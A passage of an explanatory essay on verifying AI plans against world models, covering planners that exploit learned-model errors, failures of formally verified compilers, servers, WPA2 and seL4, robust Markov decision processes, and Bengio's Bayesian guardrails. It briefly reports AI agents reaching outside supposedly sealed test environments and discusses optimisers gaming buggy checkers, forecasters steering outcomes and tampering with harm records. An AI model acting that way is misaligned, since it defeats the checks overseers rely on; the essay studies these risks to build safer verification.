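| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| No training (random play) | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, 0.1, the controller had a nearly perfect score in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the game. Search is only part of the reason for this gap. The model's monsters never shoot at that temperature, whatever the player does, so any policy would look safe. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence that an optimiser finds and uses errors in the model.

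More randomness made the imitation harder than the real game, and at a temperature of 1.15 the controller did better in the real game than in training. This resembles a conservative over-approximation, because the controller had to survive events that never happen in the real game. But nothing guarantees that the extra randomness covers the errors that matter, and a temperature of 1.30 already gave a lower score. The best temperature was found by comparing scores in the real game, which nobody could do for a power grid, where failed trials would be blackouts.

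### Planners that search too long

Eight years later, planners still exploit learned models. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners on world models that other researchers had released. In one task, an agent must go through a door in a wall to reach a goal. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new sequences around those, and repeats this 30 times. After each round, Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in the simulator to see whether it worked.

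The planner solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. On 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, the planner's final plan failed.

Tian and colleagues traced these failures to a wrong parameter. In the training images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent. Its accuracy looked normal on the usual measure, and the planner exploited the error by proposing actions that were too large. After they corrected the positions and trained the model further, the success rate rose from 39% to 82%.

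Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved along the way, while the other six lost at most 8%. Keeping all actions within the range of the training data helped only partly. On a robot-arm task, almost all actions were already within that range, and the losses stayed at 16%. Another remedy worked much better. A small network infers which actions would have caused the predicted movement, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match. This raised success on the wall task to 76% without correcting the model. Planning again after a failure raised the original planner's success to 88%, but this helps only where the first failure does no lasting damage.

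In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that using a world model to judge plans differs from using it to search for them. They used a model of a simulated robot in a maze and a planner that improves its actions in small steps. The first 10 steps cut the real distance to the goal from 25.3 to 23.0 (in the model's own units), but after 90 steps it was 23.4, even though the predicted distance had kept shrinking.

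The model then had to pick the best plan from sets of eight. Among recorded sequences of actions, it succeeded 27% of the time, where chance would give 12.5%. Among plans produced by a long search that used the model's predictions, it succeeded 12% of the time, about the same as chance.

Although a gatekeeper judges plans that something else proposes, those plans are likely to resemble the products of a long search. This is because the controller in ARIA's workflow trains on the verifier's counterexamples until it passes, and an AI that gets an error message tries again.

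A poor world model can be worse than none. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner that used a language model to predict what would happen next in a small simulated task scored 0. Random play scored 3.8, and a simple rule without any model scored 5. A planner whose world model was a program scored 7.5, the same as one that used the task's true rules. The paper notes that the software treated any unreadable reply from the language model as "nothing changes", so formatting may explain some of the failure. The planner with the language model also looked two steps ahead, while the other planners looked three.

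Nearly all these results concern neural networks that nobody can interpret, which are level 1 on the scale of world models. A search should find fewer errors in an audited model. But the error in the wall task was a factor of two in the distance something moves, and people also make that kind of mistake when they write models by hand.

### Is exploitation inevitable?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the second is actually better. It proves that if a set of policies includes some policy and all small variations on it, a model is exploitable on that set unless it ranks all the policies correctly. The theorem leaves aside cases where every policy is equally good.

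The idea of the proof is that if some small change to a policy raises its score in the model but lowers its real score, the policies before and after the change are a backwards pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two scores always rise together and the rankings agree. The result also holds if the AI may choose only among nearly optimal policies.

This is less dramatic than the title suggests, because two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order may differ by a negligible amount. The paper also bounds how large the disagreement can be. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the planner looks about h steps ahead, and the model and reality disagree on at most a share δ of the probability at any step. Then one policy cannot be better by more than h²δ in the model while the other is better by more than h²δ in reality. With a δ of 0.001 and 10 steps, that bound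 is 0.1 out of a possible 10, or 1%. With the same δ and 100 steps, it is 10 out of a possible 100, or 10%.

The theorem concerns rankings, and a verifier doesn't need to rank plans correctly. If it rejects a safe plan, we lose only the benefit of that plan. As long as the model allows everything the real tank can do, no search, however long, can find a plan that passes the check and overflows the tank. But if the model leaves out even one thing the real tank can do, a strong optimiser may find a plan that relies on it, just as it may find a gap in the specification.

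## How have formally verified systems failed in practice?

Engineers have used formally verified software for well over a decade, and researchers have spent years trying to break it. Their findings show what people leave out of a model even when they try hard to make it complete. The systems were a compiler, some servers, a Wi-Fi protocol and an operating system kernel, all easier to describe than a river or a power grid.

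### A compiler with a proof

A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions for a processor. If the compiler has a bug, a correct program can still do the wrong thing. The developers of CompCert, a compiler for the language C, wrote a computer-checked proof that the instructions it produces behave exactly as the C program prescribes. The theorem applies only if the compiler finishes without an error and the program never does anything that C leaves undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. The C99 standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined.

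Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions, and compared what they printed. If one compiler's version disagreed with the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in eleven compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source ones. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

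Six of the bugs that made the CompCert compiler produce wrong code were in its front end, an early stage that the proof did not cover at the time. One of them mishandled a conversion between number types, so the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && x) evaluated to false even though the right-hand side is always 0 or 1. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover that kind of conversion.

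Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The compiler produced an instruction with the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field, whose minimum is −32,768. The model set no limit on this number because the developers expected the assembler (the next program in the chain) to reject anything out of range. It did, so the build failed instead of producing a wrong program.

Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's optimisation passes, which had been proved correct, though it had found such bugs in every other compiler tested. By early 2011 the researchers had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could no longer find wrong-code bugs. Csmith did not then generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions, so these tests give no evidence about how CompCert handles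 them.

Later tests make the proof's advantage look smaller. John Regehr, a co-author of the Csmith study, ran two batches of a million random programs through CompCert and found no errors. With their optimisers off, GCC got one program wrong in the first batch, and neither GCC nor LLVM's C compiler, Clang, got any wrong in the second. Regehr expects both to get a few programs in a million wrong with their optimisers on. A simple compiler can therefore be very reliable without a proof. The proof allowed CompCert to produce faster code without losing that reliability.

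### What CompCert's proof takes for granted

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold and that the proof itself does not establish. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, went through CompCert's. It includes:

- The proof checker. CompCert's proofs are written for a system called Coq, in which people have found one critical bug a year on average. An old one concerned data types with more than 255 cases. It let users prove the statement "false", from which every other statement follows.
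- The axioms. CompCert adds three principles to Coq's own logic, such as the rule that every statement is either true or not true. Logicians have shown that these three do not introduce a contradiction.
- The route from the proof to a running program. Coq translates the verified compiler into another language, OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler then makes it executable. Neither step has a proof.
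- The descriptions of C and of each processor, including the PowerPC model with the missing limit.

Monniaux and Boulmé give a small example of a proof that doesn't match what the program does. They state as an axiom that an outside function always returns at least 3, then connect it to a function that returns 0. Coq proves that a test on the result is always true, but the test is false when the program runs. A wrong world model causes the same problem for a verifier, which assumes that the inflow never exceeds 4 just as Coq assumes that the function returns at least 3. CompCert avoids such axioms about outside functions. When it calls unverified code, for example to decide which values to keep in the processor's registers, it doesn't assume the answer is correct and can check it.

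They are not very worried about bugs in Coq itself, because they consider it highly unlikely that one would let a faulty optimisation into CompCert. CompCert's designers would not exploit a bug on purpose, so someone would have to trigger it by mistake without reviewers noticing, and the tests would also have to miss the faulty optimisation it was used to prove correct.

This reassurance doesn't carry over to the workflows proposed for guaranteed-safe AI, in which an untrusted AI may try millions of candidate proofs until the checker accepts one. Such a search can find a false proof that the checker accepts because of a bug, even if the AI isn't trying to cheat, just as a planner can exploit errors in a learned model. A second, independently written checker would help, because the same false proof would have to pass both. Coq comes with a separate checker that gives some of this protection.

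### Sixteen bugs in verified servers

Companies keep copies of important data on several computers so that a service keeps running if one of them crashes. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for staying consistent with one another, which is notoriously hard to implement. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are research systems whose developers proved that the code implements its protocol correctly. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months reviewing and testing the three systems and found 16 bugs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017).

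| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that handles messages | 5 | In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside the first by including a line break |
| Unverified code that writes to disk | 3 | Verdi deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Limits on memory and message size | 3 | A Verdi server ran out of stack memory when another had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind |
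| Specifications | 2 | A test in Chapar checked a condition that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Most of these bugs came from false assumptions about the systems' environment. Chapar's protocol assumed a reliable network, but the servers communicated over connections that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived twice, it could overwrite a newer one. The Verdi function that ran out of memory is a subtler case, because Coq had generated it from verified code. The proof established that the function returns the right list but did not cover its memory use.

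IronFleet's developers disputed the bug reported in its specification. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the server so that it no longer recognised repeated requests, and it still passed verification. If a bank used such a server, a customer whose payment request arrived twice could pay twice. The developers confirmed that the specification did not forbid this, but they did not call it a bug, because they did not understand the property they had proved to rule it out. They added a comment to the source code. The theorem was true either way, but someone relying on it could have expected a stronger guarantee than it provided.

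IronFleet came with software libraries built for the wrong type of machine, so the prover crashed on startup. The verifier then printed a summary with no errors, followed by a report of the crash, but the build tool stopped reading after the summary. Until somebody noticed, the build tool would approve any program, including one that claimed that false is true. Both faults were outside the verifier's core logic. A gatekeeper for an AI needs to treat a missing answer as a rejection, which this tool did not do.

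Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the bugs occur where verified code meets unverified components, in a few hundred lines that make up a tiny fraction of the trusted base. This partly reflects the scope of their study, which excluded the operating system, the core of the verifiers and the hardware. The results for IronFleet still support their conclusion, because it had the fewest unverified components of the three systems and the study found no bugs in the code that connected it to its surroundings.

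For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and each system had at least one protocol bug. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are mature products with many more features and more users to report bugs. But they had searched specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none.

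They explain this by redundancy. A verified component can be faulty only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a matching flaw that hides it. Suppose a tenth of components contain a mistake and a flaw would hide one in twenty of those mistakes. Then only one component in 200 is faulty and still passes verification. This calculation assumes the two errors are independent. If one person misunderstands the network and writes both the code and the specification, the code and the specification will be wrong in the same way.

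The 12 protocol bugs are also only about 2% of the 555 bugs. Storage code and management tools accounted for 70%, and none of the three verified systems had proofs for most of the features those parts provide. A proof can therefore eliminate one type of failure and still leave users with nearly as many failures as before.

### A secure handshake and secure encryption

When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it and the router exchange four messages called a handshake. Each sends the other a random number, and both combine these numbers with a secret derived from the password to compute a fresh key. In 2005 researchers published a proof that the handshake keeps this key secret even if an attacker can tamper with the messages. According to the blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the proof seems to be correct. Other proofs showed that the encryption itself is highly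 secure, as long as no packet number is used twice with the same key.

In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* presented KRACK, an attack that breaks WPA2 without the attacker learning the password or the key. It uses the last two messages of the four-message handshake between a device, such as a laptop, and a router. After the third message, the laptop installs the key, sets its packet counter to 0 and sends a confirmation as the fourth message. The attacker, who sits between the two, blocks the confirmation, so the router sends the third message again. The laptop then reinstalls the same key and sets the counter back to 0, so the next packets reuse the numbers of earlier ones.

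The encryption turns the key and the packet number into a string of bits k and combines it with the message m. The operation, written ⊕, gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. If two messages use the same k, an attacker who records both encrypted packets can compute

(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

The secret string cancels out. Much internet traffic is predictable, and an attacker who can guess m₁ can read m₂. With one of the three encryption methods that WPA2 allows, reusing a number also lets the attacker forge messages in both directions.

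Vanhoef and Piessens point out that their attack doesn't contradict the proofs about the handshake, because the key stays secret. The proofs about the encryption are also correct, but they explicitly assume that numbers never repeat, and nobody had proved that the handshake ensures this. The 2005 model covered how the two sides agree on a key but not what the laptop does when it reinstalls the key.

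The repairs were also hard to get right. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed some and argued informally that they would work, and the organisation responsible for the standard adopted a slightly different fix. In 2018 the two researchers found new variants of the attack that got around both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to contain the attacks. The model lets the attacker exploit repeated numbers and includes laptops' power-saving sleep mode, which turned out to matter for security. Without the repairs, the KRACK attacks work in the model. With certain repairs, Cremers and colleagues proved that the keys stay secret and that the two sides can be sure of each other's identity. This is good evidence that those repairs work, though the proof covers the design of the protocol and not the software in each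 laptop and router.

Finding the gap between the two proofs took twelve years, although the standard was public and WPA2 was used worldwide. The full standard runs to more than three thousand pages, and a modeller has to decide which ones matter.

### A verified kernel on real hardware

seL4 is a very small kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the machine and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code does what its specification requires. The proof assumed that the C compiler was correct, and Yang and colleagues mention seL4 as an example of verification that a faulty compiler can undermine. The developers later removed this assumption for some processors by extending the proof to the compiled instructions, but they still have to assume that the hardware works as described.

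In the model used to verify the seL4 kernel, memory changes only when something writes to it. In 2014 researchers showed that on many memory chips, a program that reads one row of cells many times in quick succession can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. On an affected chip, a program might therefore change data that the kernel has provably forbidden it to write.

Speculative execution causes a different problem. To save time, processors carry out instructions before they know whether the program needs them, and discard the results if it doesn't. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, published in January 2018, showed that the discarded work leaves traces in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. By timing its own memory accesses, a program can use those traces to work out secrets it has no permission to read. seL4's proof of confidentiality covers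 what programs can read from memory but not what they can learn from timing, a limit its developers stated openly, so a timing leak does not contradict their theorem. As with the poisoned water in the tank, the specification could not forbid the leak because the model had no variable for timing.

The most encouraging evidence comes from vehicles. HACMS, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, put verified software, including the seL4 kernel, on real machines and had hired attackers (red teams) try to take them over. According to Ammann's May 2026 version of the ARIA programme thesis, the verified components held up under sustained attack, including on a manned helicopter. The red teams also attacked the real hardware and the unverified code around the kernel, so the result is evidence that the model was good enough for the attacks they could think of. The thesis also acknowledges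 that proofs have historically required a great deal of work as systems grow, so HACMS is mainly evidence about small, carefully chosen components.

### Does the record carry over to rivers and people?

No one traced any of these failures to a wrong step in a proof. This supports the proponents' claim that a small checker can be trusted. It also means that a gatekeeper for a power grid or a water supply would mostly fail as these systems did, because of flaws in the description of its surroundings, which is much harder to write for a river than for a server.

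A server's surroundings are built and documented by people. Chapar's developers assumed a reliable network, but they could have looked up that their type of connection may drop messages. By contrast, no manual lists everything that can enter a river. But people can be badly wrong even about a computer's surroundings. In 2026, for example, AI agents reached outside systems from test environments that their developers had assumed were sealed.

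Assumptions about software are also easy to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that duplicates messages, interrupts disk writes and returns false error reports, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They also tested specifications by deliberately breaking the code and checking whether verification then failed. These experiments take seconds or hours of computer time and harm nobody. A water company can test a valve or a gauge this way, but it can't run such experiments on a flood or a public panic.

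Repairs also last longer in software than in a world model. Once CompCert's developer had extended the proof to the number conversions, those conversions stayed correct, because the definition of C doesn't change in response to the compiler. A world model has to describe towns that grow, rivers that shift, and people who change their behaviour when a machine starts to act on it, so an assumption that was true when an expert approved it can later become false.

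Physical systems tolerate small errors better than software does. A single flipped bit can give an attacker control of a computer, but the tank in the earlier example stays within its limits if the inflow is slightly higher than the model allows. Engineers have long used such margins to make up for what they don't know. A margin helps when the errors are small and nobody is looking for them. KRACK worked because the attackers looked for the one sequence of messages that the proofs had left out, and a planner's search can find such gaps too.

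The ARIA programme's May 2026 thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness in models of climate, epidemics and economies, where the causes are uncertain. A proof could then show that the assumptions of an epidemic model don't contradict each other, but observations would still be needed to find out whether people stay at home when told to.

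## Can one guarantee cover many possible world models?

One gap in a world model can invalidate the guarantee, so an obvious remedy is to check each plan against several models. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed-safe AI allows the guarantee to come from a single world model, a set of models, or a probability distribution over models.

In the earlier water tank example, the level is 50, the limits are 10 and 90, and the proposed outflow is 3 units an hour for 24 hours. Suppose the modellers disagree about the inflow, which stays between 2 and 4 units an hour in model A and between 2 and 5 in model B. They give A a credence (a degree of belief, as a probability) of 0.99 and B 0.01.

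In model A the level never passes 74. In model B it can rise by 2 units an hour and reach 98. B doesn't say how likely the high inflows are, so the verifier can only bound the probability of harm under B by 1. If the plan has to be safe under every model in the set, it fails. If the verifier instead weights each model by its credence, the harm bound is

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

A 20-hour plan passes under both models, because the level can reach at most 50 + 20 × 2 = 90. A 24-hour plan with an outflow of 3.5 also passes, because it keeps the level between 14 and 86.

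Requiring safety under every model handles Knightian uncertainty, because nobody has to assign probabilities to the models. Averaging over the models handles Bayesian uncertainty. Unlike an hourly chance of modelling error, the 1% here does not compound over time. If A is right whenever B is wrong, the AI could start this plan from a level of 50 every day for a year, and the probability of any overflow would still be at most 1%. But this bound depends entirely on the 0.01, which somebody had to estimate.

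The worst-case test ignores credences. Suppose we add a model C with inflows of up to 6 and a credence of one in a billion. The average barely changes, but the longest plan that passes the worst-case test shrinks from 20 hours to 13 hours and 20 minutes when the outflow is 3. Anyone who can think of a worse model can block a plan, so the worst-case test needs a rule for which models to include.

### The worst case, hour by hour

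Often the uncertain quantities are probabilities. A Markov decision process describes a system by its states, the actions available, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. In a robust Markov decision process, the modeller gives a set of possible probabilities instead of exact ones. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes this model as a game against an adversary, usually called nature, who picks the worst probabilities in the set.

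Suppose the tank has three states, "normal", "high" and "overflow", and the AI follows a fixed policy. The modellers know the hourly probabilities only as ranges:

- From normal, the level becomes high with a probability from 0.05 to 0.2 and otherwise stays normal.
- From high, it overflows with a probability from 0.01 to 0.1, returns to normal with a probability from 0.5 to 0.8, and stays high with a probability from 0.1 to 0.4.

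Write h(n, s) for the highest possible probability of an overflow within n hours, starting in state s. For the overflow state it is 1, and with no hours left it is 0 for the other two. Otherwise

h(n, s) = max Σ P(s′) × h(n − 1, s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum over all the distributions P that the ranges allow in state s.

The maximum is easy to find. First give each next state its lowest permitted probability. From high, these add up to 0.61, which leaves 0.39 to hand out. Overflow is the worst next state, so it gets as much as its range allows, which brings it to 0.1. High is the next worst and gets the remaining 0.3, so normal stays at 0.5. Repeating this for each hour gives:

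| Hours left | Worst case from normal | Worst case from high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 14% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 16.6% |

The same calculation with the most favourable probabilities gives a risk of about 0.1% over three hours starting from normal, so the ranges leave the true risk uncertain by a factor of about 40. The adversary chooses new probabilities every hour, so the 4.4% bound also holds if the true probabilities change over time within their ranges.

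This calculation is fast because it finds the worst case in each state separately. If a system has 1,000 states and two possible distributions in each, there are 2^1,000 combinations, but the verifier solves only 24,000 small problems to cover 24 hourly steps. PRISM, a widely used verification program, can do this calculation. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) explains that a modeller can write the range from 0.85 to 0.95 in PRISM where an ordinary model has a single probability.

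### When one unknown affects several states

This method gives the exact worst case only if the adversary's choices in different states are independent. This condition is called rectangularity, because the set of models is then a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses two junctions, and at both of them the same unknown share p of cars turn left and the rest turn right. If a car turns left at the first junction, the robot has to take a side street, where a car turning right at the second junction would hit it. The probability of a collision is p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%. But the recursion lets the adversary choose p separately at each junction, and setting it to 1 at the first and 0 at the second gives a collision probability of 100%.

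That figure is still a valid upper bound, because the recursion never underestimates, but it is useless here. To get the true 25%, the verifier must track the link between the two junctions, and no fast method is known for large systems with many such links. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems widely believed to have none.

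The proof starts from the well-known problem of deciding whether a network of towns and one-way roads has a tour that visits every town once and returns to the start. An adversary chooses the probabilities with which a traveller takes each road, but the chances of arriving at each town must add up to 1, just as the chances of leaving it do. This links the adversary's choices in different towns. The traveller earns a reward for each visit to the starting town, and the adversary tries to make those visits rare. With N towns, the average time between visits can't exceed N steps, and the adversary can make every return take exactly N steps only if a tour exists. Anyone who could compute the worst case could therefore tell whether there is a tour. The traveller makes no decisions, so even evaluating a single fixed policy is hard.

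The recursion can also understate what an AI can achieve by learning. In Grand-Clément's example, one of two actions always gives a reward and the other never does, but nobody knows which. A policy without memory can guarantee at most five rewards on average over ten rounds, by choosing at random each time. A policy that chooses at random once, then repeats the action if it was rewarded and switches if it wasn't, averages 9.5. The recursion misses this gain because it lets the adversary swap the two actions every round. In a safety problem, learning this way requires the first try to be harmless.

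Modellers often build the set of probabilities from data by including all those within some distance of the observed frequencies. If this method captures the true probabilities 95% of the time, the worst-case guarantee holds at least 95% of the time.

### Searching for a plausible theory that predicts harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a rule for which models to include. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The most pessimistic member's estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct estimate, whereas a vote would go wrong if the member who is right is in the minority. When some theories fit the data better than others, the estimate should also account for how plausible each theory is.

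Each theory here is a full probabilistic world model with a prior weight. After some observations, its posterior weight is proportional to the prior weight times the probability the theory assigned to those observations. Before each action, a guardrail searches for a theory that is still plausible and predicts harm, and blocks the action if the predicted harm is too likely.

The first theorem assumes independent observations, all from the same source. It says that after some finite number of observations, the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. Write w for a theory's weight and h for the harm it predicts, and let T be the true theory and C the cautious one that the search finds. With enough data the true theory has the largest weight, so

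w(T) × h(C) ≥ w(C) × h(C) ≥ w(T) × h(T).

The second step holds because C has the largest product. Dividing by w(T) gives h(C) ≥ h(T).

This theorem is weaker than it looks because its guarantee holds only once the true theory has the largest weight, and nobody knows when that happens. From then on, the guardrail could get the exact answer by using the theory with the largest weight. The search for a cautious theory is useful mainly before that point, when the guarantee does not hold.

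The search can also lower the guardrail's estimate of harm when a plan turns out to be more dangerous. For the tank, the products are 0.99 × 0 for A and 0.01 × 1 for B, so the guardrail uses B and rejects the 24-hour plan. If the modellers then find that the plan also has a 2% chance of an overflow under A, the product for A rises to 0.0198. The guardrail switches to A, and its estimate of the harm falls from 100% to 2%.

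The second theorem does not assume independent data, an assumption that rarely holds for an AI whose actions affect what it observes next. Its proof uses the kind of argument used to bound the incubator's risk. If the observations come from the true theory, then 1 divided by that theory's weight is a supermartingale, so for any δ, the probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ.

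The guardrail then ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never drops the true theory, and the highest probability of harm that any kept theory predicts is an upper bound on the true probability at every step.

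Suppose an old spillway upstream is closed in model A of the tank and open in model B. Each inspection has a one in three chance of noticing an open spillway and never reports a closed one as open. To be 95% sure of keeping B if it is true, the operators set α just below 0.0005, which is 0.05 times B's starting weight of 0.01. At first the guardrail keeps B and rejects the 24-hour plan. Each clean report cuts the odds of B by a third. After eight clean reports, B's weight is about 0.0004, so the guardrail drops B and approves the plan. If the spillway is open, the probability of eight clean reports in a row is (2/3)^8, or 3.9%, which is within the promised 5%.

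This works well with two theories. With a very large number of theories, the true one may have a prior weight of one in a billion, and α would have to be below 5 in 100 billion. The guardrail would then keep many far-fetched theories, some of which predict harm from almost any action. The operators also can't calculate the right α, because they don't know which theory is true or what prior weight it had.

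The rule has one clear advantage over trusting reports of harm. A theory about harm and a theory about *recorded* harm agree as long as the records are accurate, so data from that period can't distinguish them. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories, so if the first counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt.

### A slot machine that explodes

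Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a slot machine with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and an unknown list of ten yes-or-no values determines which features count, so there are 1,024 possible lists. An arm's average payout is the number of its features that count, with a standard deviation of 1. The game lasts up to 25 rounds, but it ends early if a payout exceeds a fixed limit and the machine explodes. The agent prefers arms with high payouts, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

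A guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated probability of an explosion is above a threshold. Over 10,000 games the results were:

| How the guardrail estimates harm | What happened |
|---|---|
| From the true theory, which a real guardrail wouldn't know | Almost no explosions at strict thresholds, many at a threshold of 0.1 |
| As a weighted average over all theories | No explosions at strict thresholds, frequent ones at looser thresholds |
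| As the worst case among plausible theories, α near 1 | It rarely blocked an arm, and explosions were frequent |
| The same, α near 0 | It blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions and low payouts |
| The same, α in between | Similar to the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| From the theory with the largest product | About as cautious as with α near 0 |

Even the guardrail with perfect knowledge did badly at a threshold of 0.1, because a 10% risk per action compounds to about 93% over 25 rounds. The limit on risk per action has to be far stricter than the limit for the whole task.

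The cautious guardrail showed no consistent advantage over plain averaging except when it blocked almost everything. With large values of α, it also usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding. The test was also easy, because the true theory was certain to be among 1,024 that a computer can score one by one.

### Scientist AI

A guardrail for an AI that acts in the world would need theories about chemistry, software and people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without acting in it. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would help human scientists and assist research on safer AI. It would also check the actions that AI agents propose by estimating the probability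 of various harms and blocking an action if the risk is above what people are willing to accept.

The plan is meant to keep the checker from becoming an agent. An election forecast, for instance, can change the result it predicts, and a system trained on its accuracy might learn to use that influence to make its forecasts come true. The researchers therefore propose asking for predictions about an imagined world in which Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence.

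They also argue that Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data and the prior weights, and more computation brings the system closer to it. But more computation can't supply a theory that the system has no way to express. With finite computation, an error of unknown size remains, and an agent that searches hard for approved actions may find the places where the checker is wrong. Bengio and colleagues list this last problem among six open problems in the oracle paper, along with how to estimate the weights and how to find the cautious theory quickly enough.

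In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. Four of the oracle paper's seven authors list LawZero as an affiliation. The theorems and the slot machine cover only a small part of the Scientist AI plan, since they leave out natural language, learned approximations of the weights, and theories too large to write down in full.

### If none of the models is true

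All these guarantees assume that the true model is among those considered. The worst-case guarantee requires it to be in the set, and both guardrail theorems require it to have a positive prior weight. No real river exactly matches any listed model, so it matters what happens to the guarantees when a model is only close to the truth.

With independent data, the weight then moves to the theories closest to the truth, meaning those that predict the data best on average. A theory can be close in this sense and still be badly wrong about danger. Suppose storms hit the tank's stream in one hour out of 1,000, and the inflow is above 3 in half of the other hours. One theory is right about the ordinary hours but puts the chance of a storm in any hour at one in a million. A second theory is right about storms but puts the share of ordinary hours with an inflow above 3 at 60%. Relative entropy, the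 usual measure of distance from the truth, is about 0.006 per hour for the first theory and 0.020 for the second. In the long run, nearly all the weight goes to the first theory, which underestimates the chance of a storm by a factor of 1,000.

The weights may also never settle. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the true process is a fair coin, but the only two theories available give heads a probability of p and 1 − p. If p is 90%, the second theory gives heads 10%. Whenever there have been ten more heads than tails, which is common after a hundred tosses, the odds are 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, to one in favour of the first theory. Tails will later take the lead and the odds will swing just as far the other way, and these swings will continue forever. If tails means harm, a guardrail that drops implausible theories will at times estimate the risk at 10% when it is 50%.

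The worst-case test handles this coin better because it uses the highest risk in the set, 90%, which is above the true 50%. Grand-Clément notes that when the uncertainty is independent across states, adding every mixture of the models to the set doesn't change the worst case for a fixed policy. The test therefore covers a true model that is a mixture of those in the set, even though none of them is correct. If the true model lies slightly outside the set, the bound for errors in a single model applies to the nearest model in it, and the risk grows with every step. Neither test helps if something is missing from all the models, such as the tank's leak.

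### Hypotheses that leave things open

A more radical response is to stop requiring complete models. By the early 1990s, the philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley had developed a theory of imprecise probability, in which a belief can be a set of probability distributions, often called a credal set. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel built on this idea in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose world is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully.

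An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, so it can specify one fact about the world and leave the rest open. The agent has credences over such hypotheses. It takes the worst case within each hypothesis, then averages these worst cases, weighted by its credences. The 0.01 bound for the tank has this form, since model A and model B each specify a range and only the choice between them has probabilities. The guarantee holds only if the truth fits one of the hypotheses, but that hypothesis can be incomplete. For example, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that predict the result of one recommended action and allow any result for the others.

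Researchers have shown that agents can learn with such hypotheses in simple settings. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) replaces the probability distributions of a slot machine problem with credal sets and proves limits on the agent's regret, which is how much it loses compared with an agent that knew the right credal set from the start. In many cases the regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The paper leaves open when such an algorithm can run efficiently, and whether the results extend to problems where actions change the state of the world, as they do in the tank. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, and reports better worst-case results than classical methods, as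 one would expect from agents that plan for the worst case.

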